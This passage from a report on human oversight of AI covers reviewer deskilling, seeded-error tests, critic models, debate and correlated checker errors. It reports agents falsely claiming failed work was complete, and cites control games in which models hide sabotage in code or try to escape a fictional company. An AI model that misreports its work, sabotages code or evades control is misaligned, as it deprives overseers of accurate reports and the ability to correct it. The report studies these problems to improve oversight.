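It is harder to show that the gap is growing, because that requires comparable scores over time. Agents are also improving at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, put the best agent at 15.8 per cent, up from 2.5 per cent when the index began. A model that scores 98 per cent on a mathematics test has almost no room to improve its score, so the gap between its mathematics and freelance scores could shrink while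 the difference in usefulness grows.

In June 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave models office tasks involving thousands of messy files. The leading model met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

People may keep their edge in open-ended work because nobody has a quick test of whether an answer is good, so developers have little to train the model against and its progress is slower. The lack of a quick test also makes the work hard to review. The reviewers in the experiment with the two papers were unusually well prepared, having spent months on the exact question, and each review still took days.

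Reviewers without that preparation are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down about half of the papers that got in. The reviewers were experts judging work in their own field, and they had more time than most officials have for a case file.

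Some faults appear only when somebody acts on the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes earlier tests in which experts judged a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' own. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The review also reports that 641 of 849 failed agent runs ended with a message that the work was complete, so a reviewer can't rely on the agent's messages to reveal a failure.

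Reviewers who are better than the model at a task still need enough time to check its work. An analyst who could write a sounder assessment in eight hours may approve the model's weaker one if they have only ten minutes to read it.

### Games between weak overseers and strong opponents

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In each game, one AI model, the "Guard", tries to catch or contain another, called "Houdini". The researchers played many pairs of models against each other and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role.

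Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The chance is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal and about 9 per cent when Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

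| Game | Guard's job | Who gains more from greater ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

The gap is in general ability, and the success rates are calculated from fitted lines, not measured in games played at that gap. They also assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Debate's 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate looks much safer than the other three games partly because a Guard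 acting at random would almost never win those.

The games suggest that the size of the gap between reviewer and system doesn't by itself determine whether a clause fails. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because their sabotage was more likely to work, and the sabotage that worked was no harder to spot. In a simple counting game, extra ability stopped helping once a model knew the winning strategy. The same is probably true of looking up a citation, since a reviewer who knows how to search a legal database gains little from being cleverer.

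The games are weak evidence about workplaces, and they could err in either direction. They may be too pessimistic, because Houdini was told to beat the Guard and most of a model's mistakes at work aren't attempts to fool anyone. But the Guard always knew it had an opponent, whereas a benefits official who sees 99 sound recommendations for every bad one has much less reason to be suspicious. The players were also models from 2025 or earlier, not people, and no Guard could phone a patient or go and look at a machine. The researchers note that much of the sabotage would have been obvious to a human.

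### A likely order of failure

The table puts the clauses in the order in which they seem likely to fail, starting with the earliest.

| What the person must do | Model's lead | Cost of a check compared with the work | When errors show | Time per case | Reviewer's own information | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an agent's actions | Large at spotting danger | Low for simple commands, high for scripts | At once or much later | Seconds | Some, such as what a file is for | Often |
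| Override a risk score | Over most judges in one study | About the same | Months later, if ever | Minutes | Some, from the hearing | Partly |
| Review the basis of a clinical recommendation | Large on written cases | Low for a guideline, high for a complex model | Days to years later | Minutes | Some, from the patient | Depends on the treatment |
| Verify open-ended analysis | Usually none yet on whole tasks | Nearly the same | Late or never | Minutes to hours | Varies | Depends on the decision |
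| Review code | Large on well-defined tasks | Lower, if the tests are good | When it runs, or months later | Minutes to hours | Knowledge of the company's systems | Usually |
| Verify citations | Makes little difference | Very low | As soon as someone looks | Minutes | Not needed | Yes, before filing |
| Hear an appeal | Makes little difference if there are new facts | Low for a single fact | During the appeal | Hours | The applicant's account | Usually |
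| Stop a machine | Makes little difference | Very low | At once, if visible | Seconds | A view of the scene | Yes, by restarting |

### Clauses that already fail

Clauses that require people to approve an agent's actions fail first, because reviewers run out of time and attention before their ability matters. Anthropic's testers approved most clearly dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked most of them. Better models will make dangerous requests rarer, so reviewers will have even less reason to read each request. This ranking would be wrong if developers working on their own employer's systems refused most planted dangerous commands, including those that came after 50 harmless ones.

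Human overrides of risk scores have failed in at least one setting where the scores come from fairly simple statistics, so the failure did not require any advance in AI. In one study, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They also had little chance to improve, because a judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

The evidence is mixed. In Dane County, the judge was more accurate than the algorithm, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were good at noticing faulty scores. The clause would move down the list if several courts measured their judges' overrides and found that most of them improved on the score.

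Relying on clinicians to review the basis of the software's recommendation also fails on current evidence, but only where the software is more accurate than the clinician. In all four clinical datasets where it was, the final decisions were worse than the software's own. Patients may still do better than they would with an unaided doctor, so these results are a reason to doubt the review rather than the software.

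Part of the clinical check should keep working, because a doctor can compare a recommendation with a guideline or know that the patient has stopped taking a drug. To show that the rest works, a trial would have to give clinicians advice from a model that outperforms them, along with the disclosed basis for that advice, and include some deliberately wrong recommendations. If clinicians rejected most of the wrong recommendations and very few of the right ones, the clause would belong much lower in the table.

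### Clauses likely to fail next

A clause that requires reviewers to verify open-ended analysis still works when the reviewer knows the file and has time to read it. Epoch's results suggest that such a reviewer can often improve on a model's draft. But once the model catches up, there is no easier check to rely on, because a full check takes nearly as much skill and time as doing the analysis.

That failure will also be hard to notice, because bad analysis seldom comes to light the way an invented judgment does. An organisation could test for it by planting serious omissions in summaries of files its reviewers haven't read. If reviewers with half an hour each found most of the omissions, and kept finding them after each change of model, this clause would belong much later in the order of failure.

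Clauses that require human code review should last somewhat longer, even though models are further ahead at programming than at most office work. A reviewer can run the code, see whether it does what the company needs and reverse the merge if it doesn't. Senior engineers also know things about their own systems that nobody has written down.

Code review is the least certain placement in the table, and it could easily fail before the checking of analysis does. Agents already write code faster than people can read it, and automated tests miss any mistake they share with the code. If a company planted faults in changes that still passed all their tests, and its senior engineers approved most of those changes, code review would belong with the clauses that have already failed.

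### Clauses that can survive better models

Staff who look up every citation will go on catching false ones as models improve, because a more capable model can't make an invented judgment appear in the law reports. They will find fewer, and they will seldom reject a real case, since a search rarely makes one look invented. A rule requiring this check usually fails because nobody did the search. The check itself would be inadequate if lawyers who opened every source still approved invented cases in any number, for example because fabricated judgments had entered the databases.

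An appeal protects people by bringing in facts that were missing from the first decision, such as a tenant's burst pipe, which even an excellent model can't know about unless someone tells it. If the official only rereads the same file, the appeal is another attempt to override the score and will fail about as early as other overrides. An agency could find out which kind of appeal it has by recording why appeals succeed. If few successful appeals turned on new facts, the appeal clause would belong among those that fail first.

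The operator's power to stop a machine should last longest, provided that the danger is visible, a safe state exists and the operator has time to act. It also relies on spatial judgement, at which people still compare well with models. In Google's test, 31 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and an operator watching a robot arm near a colleague has to judge the same things. This ranking would be wrong if attentive operators with a working stop button often reacted too late to a danger they could see.

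Stopping a software agent is much less dependable, because the agent can delete a database in a second and the person watching may see only a line of text. For such an agent, a clause that relies on a stop button belongs near the top of the table, alongside clauses that require a person to approve its actions.

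## Testing reviewers and keeping their skills

Some of the clauses that still work depend on a skill that reviewers could lose. An analyst can improve on a model's draft because they have written many assessments themselves, but they get little practice if the model writes all the first drafts.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants, where automatic controls had left operators to monitor the controls and take over when they failed. Skills deteriorate without use, so expert operators may lose their expertise after a period of only monitoring. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the process normally. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

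Reviewers also see fewer mistakes to learn from as models improve, and they learn nothing from the errors they miss unless somebody tells them later. A reviewer who checks 40 cases a day and catches 30 per cent of the model's errors would catch two or three a day if the model were 80 per cent accurate, but only about one every eight working days if it were 99 per cent accurate.

New staff may never have done the task alone. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Some recruiters may already be in that position. One participant interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." Employers may also be hiring fewer beginners. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) cites a 16 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations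 highly exposed to AI. AI may not explain all of that fall, but an organisation that hires few juniors now will have few experienced reviewers in ten years.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths, then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

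The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This comparison can't establish that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no record of how long the examinations took. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients in the later period, which was also below the original rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The patients or the pace of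 work may therefore have changed as well as the doctors' unaided skill.

Other measures were more reassuring. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, and the fall in total adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The results are some evidence against such a loss, but advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change in how many the doctors found.

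van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors who use AI practise some skills less because they turn their attention to other parts of the job. They don't think this is harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

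The closest thing to a replication found no statistically significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 per cent after stopping. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

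The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall of up to about five points. AI also made no significant difference to their detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone, in which case it could persist at a hospital that keeps using AI.

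A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. The colonoscopy evidence therefore consists of one contested finding of lost skill and two studies that found none. It is relevant to review because doctors need this skill to notice growths that the AI missed.

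### Evidence from other professions

The most relevant experiment outside medicine is a randomised trial from January 2026, described in the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers do exercises with a programming library, with or without AI. Those with AI scored about 50 per cent on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the engineers with AI were weaker at reading and debugging code, skills that a code reviewer needs.

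The trial tested how well people learned something new, so its results are more relevant to new staff than to experienced ones. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) also cautions that there is little evidence on how long such effects last.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was unavailable, and their scores with AI were higher than the scores they would get alone. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, but an employer still can't judge a reviewer's own ability from work done with the system.

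In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy reported that they had become slower at planning treatments by hand since adopting an AI tool. One physicist, who always checked the AI, sometimes doubted their own judgement when the AI disagreed. This evidence is weak because it consists mostly of staff's own accounts and an informal workshop exercise. Still, a reviewer who has lost confidence may fail to correct an error they have seen.

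### How to run a test with seeded errors

Airport security has a well-established way of testing reviewers. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. An organisation can do the same with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that it places among real cases. A sound procedure would look like this:

1. Collect errors that resemble the model's own, including omissions. The best are real errors that somebody discovered later.
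2. Put them into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which cases they are.
3. Include outputs that are known to be right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.
4. Intercept every planted case after the review, so that no patient or claimant suffers from it.
5. Tell reviewers promptly what they caught and missed, since people learn little without feedback.
6. Repeat the test with new errors whenever the model changes.

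Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Frequent planted errors would also make reviewers more vigilant than they are in ordinary work, which would inflate the catch rate. But testing at a realistic rate takes time. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, an organisation needs 20,000 cases to test reviewers on 200 errors. Ten reviewers who each check 40 cases a day would need 50 working days.

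An organisation that publishes its catch rate should also explain how it measured the rate, so that outsiders can compare it with those of other organisations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading AI companies choose whether to disclose how far they have handed research and review to AI agents, and that each uses its own metrics.

A laboratory experiment suggests that asking reviewers how well they are doing isn't enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the available checks did not reveal. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some failed to produce any evidence that would expose the defect, and others saw such evidence but misread it. Participants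 fixed 27.8 per cent of defects in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second. Encountering errors may therefore be useful practice, though participants may also have improved because they were more familiar with the tasks.

### If reviewers catch 60 of 200 seeded errors

Suppose a benefits office plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 60. The catch rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about:

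0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.3 ± 0.064

So the true rate for errors like these is probably between 24 and 36 per cent. This calculation treats the 200 results as independent, and the interval would be wider if a few reviewers accounted for most of the misses. The test also gives little information about individuals. If ten reviewers saw 20 errors each, one who caught six could have a true catch rate from about 15 to 52 per cent, which is far too imprecise for ranking or disciplining staff.

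The office should decide before the test what result would be good enough. If its policy requires reviewers to catch at least half of serious errors, the reviewers have clearly failed, because even the top of the interval is well below 50 per cent. The office should then stop treating the review as adequate protection, and restrict the system or add another safeguard while it finds out what went wrong.

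The test should also count false corrections. Suppose the same reviewers wrongly changed 20 of 1,000 outputs that were known to be right, and the model is 95 per cent accurate. In 1,000 ordinary cases, they would catch 15 of the 50 errors and wrongly change 19 of the 950 right answers, so the review would slightly reduce accuracy. The test can't rule out a small benefit, since the true number of wrong changes could be anywhere from 12 to 29. Either way, about 35 of the model's 50 errors would get past the reviewers.

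To find the cause, the office can give the files containing the 140 missed errors to equally qualified colleagues who haven't seen them. It mixes these files with sound ones, warns the colleagues that some contain errors, and gives them as much time as they want. An error counts as caught only if a colleague identifies the actual mistake.

If reviewers find 90 of the 140, careful review could catch about 150 of the original 200, or 75 per cent. The main problem is then attention or time, and a lower workload might solve it. If they find only 20, careful review would catch 40 per cent, and the office would need either more expert reviewers or a different kind of safeguard.

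### Conditions and indicators for useful review

Seeded errors show how well a review works, but an employer also needs to know which part of it to fix. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists seven conditions for effective human review in software security, with indicators for each. The framework is a proposal and Ghanem reports no new experiment, but most of it would suit other kinds of work. Each indicator can also look good while the review is poor:

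| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided and keeps in practice | Catch rate on seeded faults when working unaided | Planted faults may be easier than real ones |
| There is enough time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | A file can stay open while nobody reads it |
| The evidence and the machine's uncertainty are available | Audit of decision records for missing fields | The reviewer may ignore a complete record |
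| The reviewer judges before seeing the machine's answer | Share of decisions with a prior judgement; rate of disagreement | A hasty guess counts as a judgement |
| The reviewer stays vigilant | Catch rate over time; override rate against the machine's error rate | Reviewers may override the wrong cases |
| The reviewer is independent of the team behind the model | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | An independent reviewer may still not recognise the error |
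| Someone can halt the system | Time taken to halt it in drills | Staff may hesitate when a halt would be costly |

Override rates are the easiest of these to collect. If a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers override it 20 times, they can't have caught more than 40 per cent of its errors. A higher rate is harder to interpret because many of the overrides may be wrong. The reviewers in the benefits office would wrongly override the model in more than half of the 34 cases they overrode per 1,000, even though 34 overrides looks reasonable for a model with 50 errors.

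Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but this holds only over enough cases. A model that is 99 per cent accurate has about a 60 per cent chance of making no errors in a batch of 50 cases, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override.

### Recording a judgement first

An employer can protect reviewers' independence by hiding the machine's answer until they have recorded their own answer and the reason for it. Reviewers then see the machine's answer, make a final decision and explain any change. Ghanem hypothesises that people who judge first will share fewer of the machine's mistakes, but says nobody has tested this directly. Research by Buçinca and colleagues offers some indirect support, as designs that made people form a judgement first reduced over-reliance.

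Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't guarantee better decisions, since clinicians who did this have still done worse than a more accurate AI. The procedure may be more useful for practice and measurement. Records of the first and final answers show how accurate each reviewer is alone, and whether their answers get better or worse after they see the AI's. The records could also help an employer in Colorado prove that its managers reviewed candidates independently.

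The reviewer has to do the whole task, which removes most of the time saved, but an organisation could require this for a random tenth of cases and still collect useful evidence.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions justify those decisions in their own words. Writing a justification is harder to do mechanically than ticking a box, but Bainbridge observed that operators can fill in a log without noticing the numbers they write. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the justifications and compare them with the files.

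### Minimum time for each case

A minimum review time should be based on how long careful reviewers take. If those who catch most of the seeded errors spend a median of 12 minutes on a file, a reviewer with seven hours a day can handle 35 files. A manager with 100 files a day then needs three reviewers or must send fewer files for review.

Such a limit would have exposed the insurance doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. A timer that stops staff from approving a file too soon is less useful, because they can open the file and do something else while they wait. The limit has to apply to the manager who assigns the work as well as to the reviewer.

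### Scheduled work without AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Airlines use simulators to rehearse emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in flight. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, recommends that employers require similar practice for knowledge workers who use AI. One radiation oncologist in the study of radiotherapy staff voluntarily writes at least one treatment plan a week without the AI.

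The practice should include the difficult parts of the job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2014 aviation study by Casner, which found that pilots' cognitive skills had faded more than their manual ones. For an analyst, the difficult part is probably reading a whole file and deciding what matters. Rewriting a model's summary would exercise little of that skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that reducing AI use is not enough to improve people's unaided performance.

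Employers should also test people without AI before making them reviewers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even when only one has learned the skill, and Yao's results suggest that testing them without AI helps tell them apart.

Unaided practice can harm people if the AI is better at the task. In a colonoscopy without AI, for example, the doctor might miss a growth that the AI would have found. Doctors can avoid this by practising on recordings of old cases, or by finishing their own examination before the AI checks the images. Either arrangement takes staff time, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to cancel it unless the policy reserves the hours.

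### What testing and practice cannot do

Testers can plant only errors that somebody knows how to recognise. Bainbridge made the same point about simulators, which can't reproduce unknown faults. A catch rate of 90 per cent on planted errors may therefore be weak evidence that reviewers would catch the model's subtlest mistakes.

Errors of omission are hard to catch, but an organisation can plant them in a test because whoever deletes a fact knows it is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. The study didn't measure how often people catch such errors, and Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, but the result suggests that a test containing only false statements would be too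 easy.

Organisations can test reviewers on errors that no reviewer recognised at the time, such as a diagnosis that a later scan disproved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people discovered each defect during review, after it, or once the work was in use. An organisation that kept such records could take the defects its reviewers missed and plant copies of them in its next test.

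The records would also show whether the planted errors are too easy to catch. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can be applied to human reviewers. It divides the share of the model's own errors they miss by the share of independently planted errors they miss. Suppose the benefits office, whose reviewers missed 70 per cent of planted errors, fully re-examines a random sample of old cases and finds that they missed 84 per cent of the model's own errors. The ratio is then 1.2, and the reviewers caught 16 per cent of the model's errors, about half the 30 per cent that the test suggested. This figure leaves out any errors that the re-examination also missed.

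Working unaided every week may keep an analyst as good at writing assessments as they were last year. But if the model now writes better ones, the analyst may have made many of its remaining mistakes too, and more practice at the same level won't reveal them. The organisation should still pay for the practice, because it may need the analyst to do the work when the system fails, but it should find another way to catch the model's mistakes.

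## Using other AI systems and machine-checked proofs to check AI work

When careful, well-practised reviewers still miss a model's mistakes, an organisation can have a second model help them. Most researchers call this "scalable oversight", though *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses "amplified oversight", because scaling can also mean reviewing more outputs. The help is useful only if it leaves the reviewer with something easier to judge than the original answer.

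### Critic models

A critic model takes a task and another model's answer and returns a list of suspected faults. The reviewer decides which faults are real and corrects the answer. For example, a critic might flag that a summary of a benefits claim omits a letter from the claimant's doctor. The official reviewing the summary can open the file and look for the letter, which is far easier than noticing the omission unprompted. But if the critic flags that the summary gives the letter too little weight, the official has to weigh the medical evidence. If the critic flags nothing, the official can't tell whether the summary is sound or the critic missed a fault.

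AI critics can find real problems, as they did in the agent's two research papers. Judging by Litvak's test on psychology papers, they are less reliable at finding omissions, which human reviewers most need help with.

There is little recent evidence on whether critics make human reviewers more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system that is usually right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is "non-trivial". Shi and colleagues tested two related kinds of help, and raters corrected fewer of the model's errors when given either one. One kind showed raters three candidate answers. On a set of questions about deceptive AI, when the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

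In the other method, Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, raters were right 21.8 per cent of the time with this help and 36.2 per cent without it. In one dataset Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so the raters had few left to answer.

The most worrying result is that raters were less accurate with help when judging detailed unsafe plans by AI agents. They judged 89.7 per cent of these plans correctly when working alone, compared with 81.2 per cent when they saw candidate answers and 84.9 per cent when Gemini split up the task. Both methods suggested answers, though. A critic that only points to possible faults might leave reviewers more independent, since they would be checking those faults instead of adopting an answer.

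### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In a dispute over a claimant's income, for instance, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether one payment was wages or a loan. The judge must be able to recognise the better argument about that payment, but doesn't have to be able to work out the whole case.

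*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few lay people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false answer, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three arguments of up to 100 words.

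People who read a debate were right 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant rise. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a significant change.

This result is encouraging but modest. The people who read a debate began below 50 per cent, so they could have improved by guessing at random. Judging by the percentages, there were 92 of them, too few to show that their final score of 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

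Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers grouped participants and counted their answers as votes, weighted by confidence. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. An organisation that uses debate should therefore probably have several people judge each debate separately and then count their votes.

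Debate seems to help most when the debaters know more than the judge. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When they had no such advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters are likely to be better at this when officials oversee a stronger model, but those officials may also find the arguments hardest to assess.

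### A second model that approves routine cases

A second model can also handle most cases so that the reviewer doesn't have to. It checks each output or proposed action against rules about what counts as risky, then approves it or refers it to a person. The automated check that replaced most permission requests in Claude Code works similarly. The reviewer must still be able to judge the referred cases, which are likely to be harder than average. Someone must also decide how cautious the second model should be and examine a sample of what it approves.

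*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to find harmful requests. After each response, Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another AI system about misuse, so they don't show how well a model would find its own factual mistakes.

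Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that the system flags exactly 78 per cent of harmful conversations and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers have to read only about 1 per cent of the conversations, but about 13 out of every 14 flags are false alarms. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most serious cases, but nobody will read the 220 harmful conversations that the system didn't flag.

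To catch wrong answers, the second model has to identify which answers are doubtful. Shi and colleagues found that routing between people and models gained nothing on average, and one likely reason is that the models' stated confidence is an imperfect guide to whether they are right. Anthropic's Sonnet gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For Gemini the figure was 68 per cent. A system that refers only low-confidence answers would therefore let many confident mistakes through.

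### A weaker model checking a stronger one

An organisation may prefer an older, weaker model as the checker because it has tested that model for longer and knows its faults. The weaker model scores the stronger one's outputs for how suspicious they look, and a person examines the most suspicious cases. That person must be able to judge both those cases and whether the organisation is right to trust the weaker model.

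Carro and colleagues tested the weaker model's side of this by replacing their human judges with AI models that generally score lower than the debaters on standard benchmarks:

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
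| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Gemma, a very small model, ended up about as accurate as guessing. The contrast with people comes partly from differences in starting accuracy, since a more accurate judge has more right answers to lose. Whatever the cause, an organisation shouldn't treat the results for people as a reason to replace its human judges with a weaker model.

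A weaker model is more promising when the check is easy but tedious. It could look up every citation in a law firm's briefs, and a person can quickly check any that it reports as false.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of a model's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of the errors (0.1 × 0.1), so 10 of every 1,000 get through. If they miss exactly the same errors, 100 get through, the same number as with one checker.

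Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is φ, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

Shi and colleagues measured correlations of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between a person and a model. At those correlations, if each checker misses 10 per cent of errors, two models would together miss 6.4 per cent, and a person and a model 4.7 per cent. Both are much worse than the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the correlations come from answering questions, not from checking answers. They do suggest that a human checker can be worth more than a second model with the same miss rate.

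Other measurements also show models sharing mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, though some overlap is inevitable when a question has few wrong options. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

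The models also seem to repeat their shared mistakes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined four models' answers to 46 difficult questions, six of which all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to choose it very consistently. The study was small and exploratory, but a reviewer could easily mistake such consistent agreement for confirmation.

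Better models may still make the same errors as the systems they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered hundreds of older models, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Models can also be biased judges of quality. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Using models from different developers should help, though the Colombian result shows it won't remove the problem. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven AI judges, gave some of them false beliefs about the topic, and let them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted it 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models from several developers, the figures were 11.1 and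 27.8 per cent respectively, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

An organisation can measure how much a second checker adds by planting errors in a piece of work, giving that work to both checkers, and counting the errors they both miss. Multiplying their separate miss rates would probably underestimate the share of errors that both miss.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a person can rely on a result without being able to follow the argument for it. The program Lean takes a theorem statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules. It accepts the proof only if every step is valid, no matter how clever or persuasive the author was. The person only needs to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

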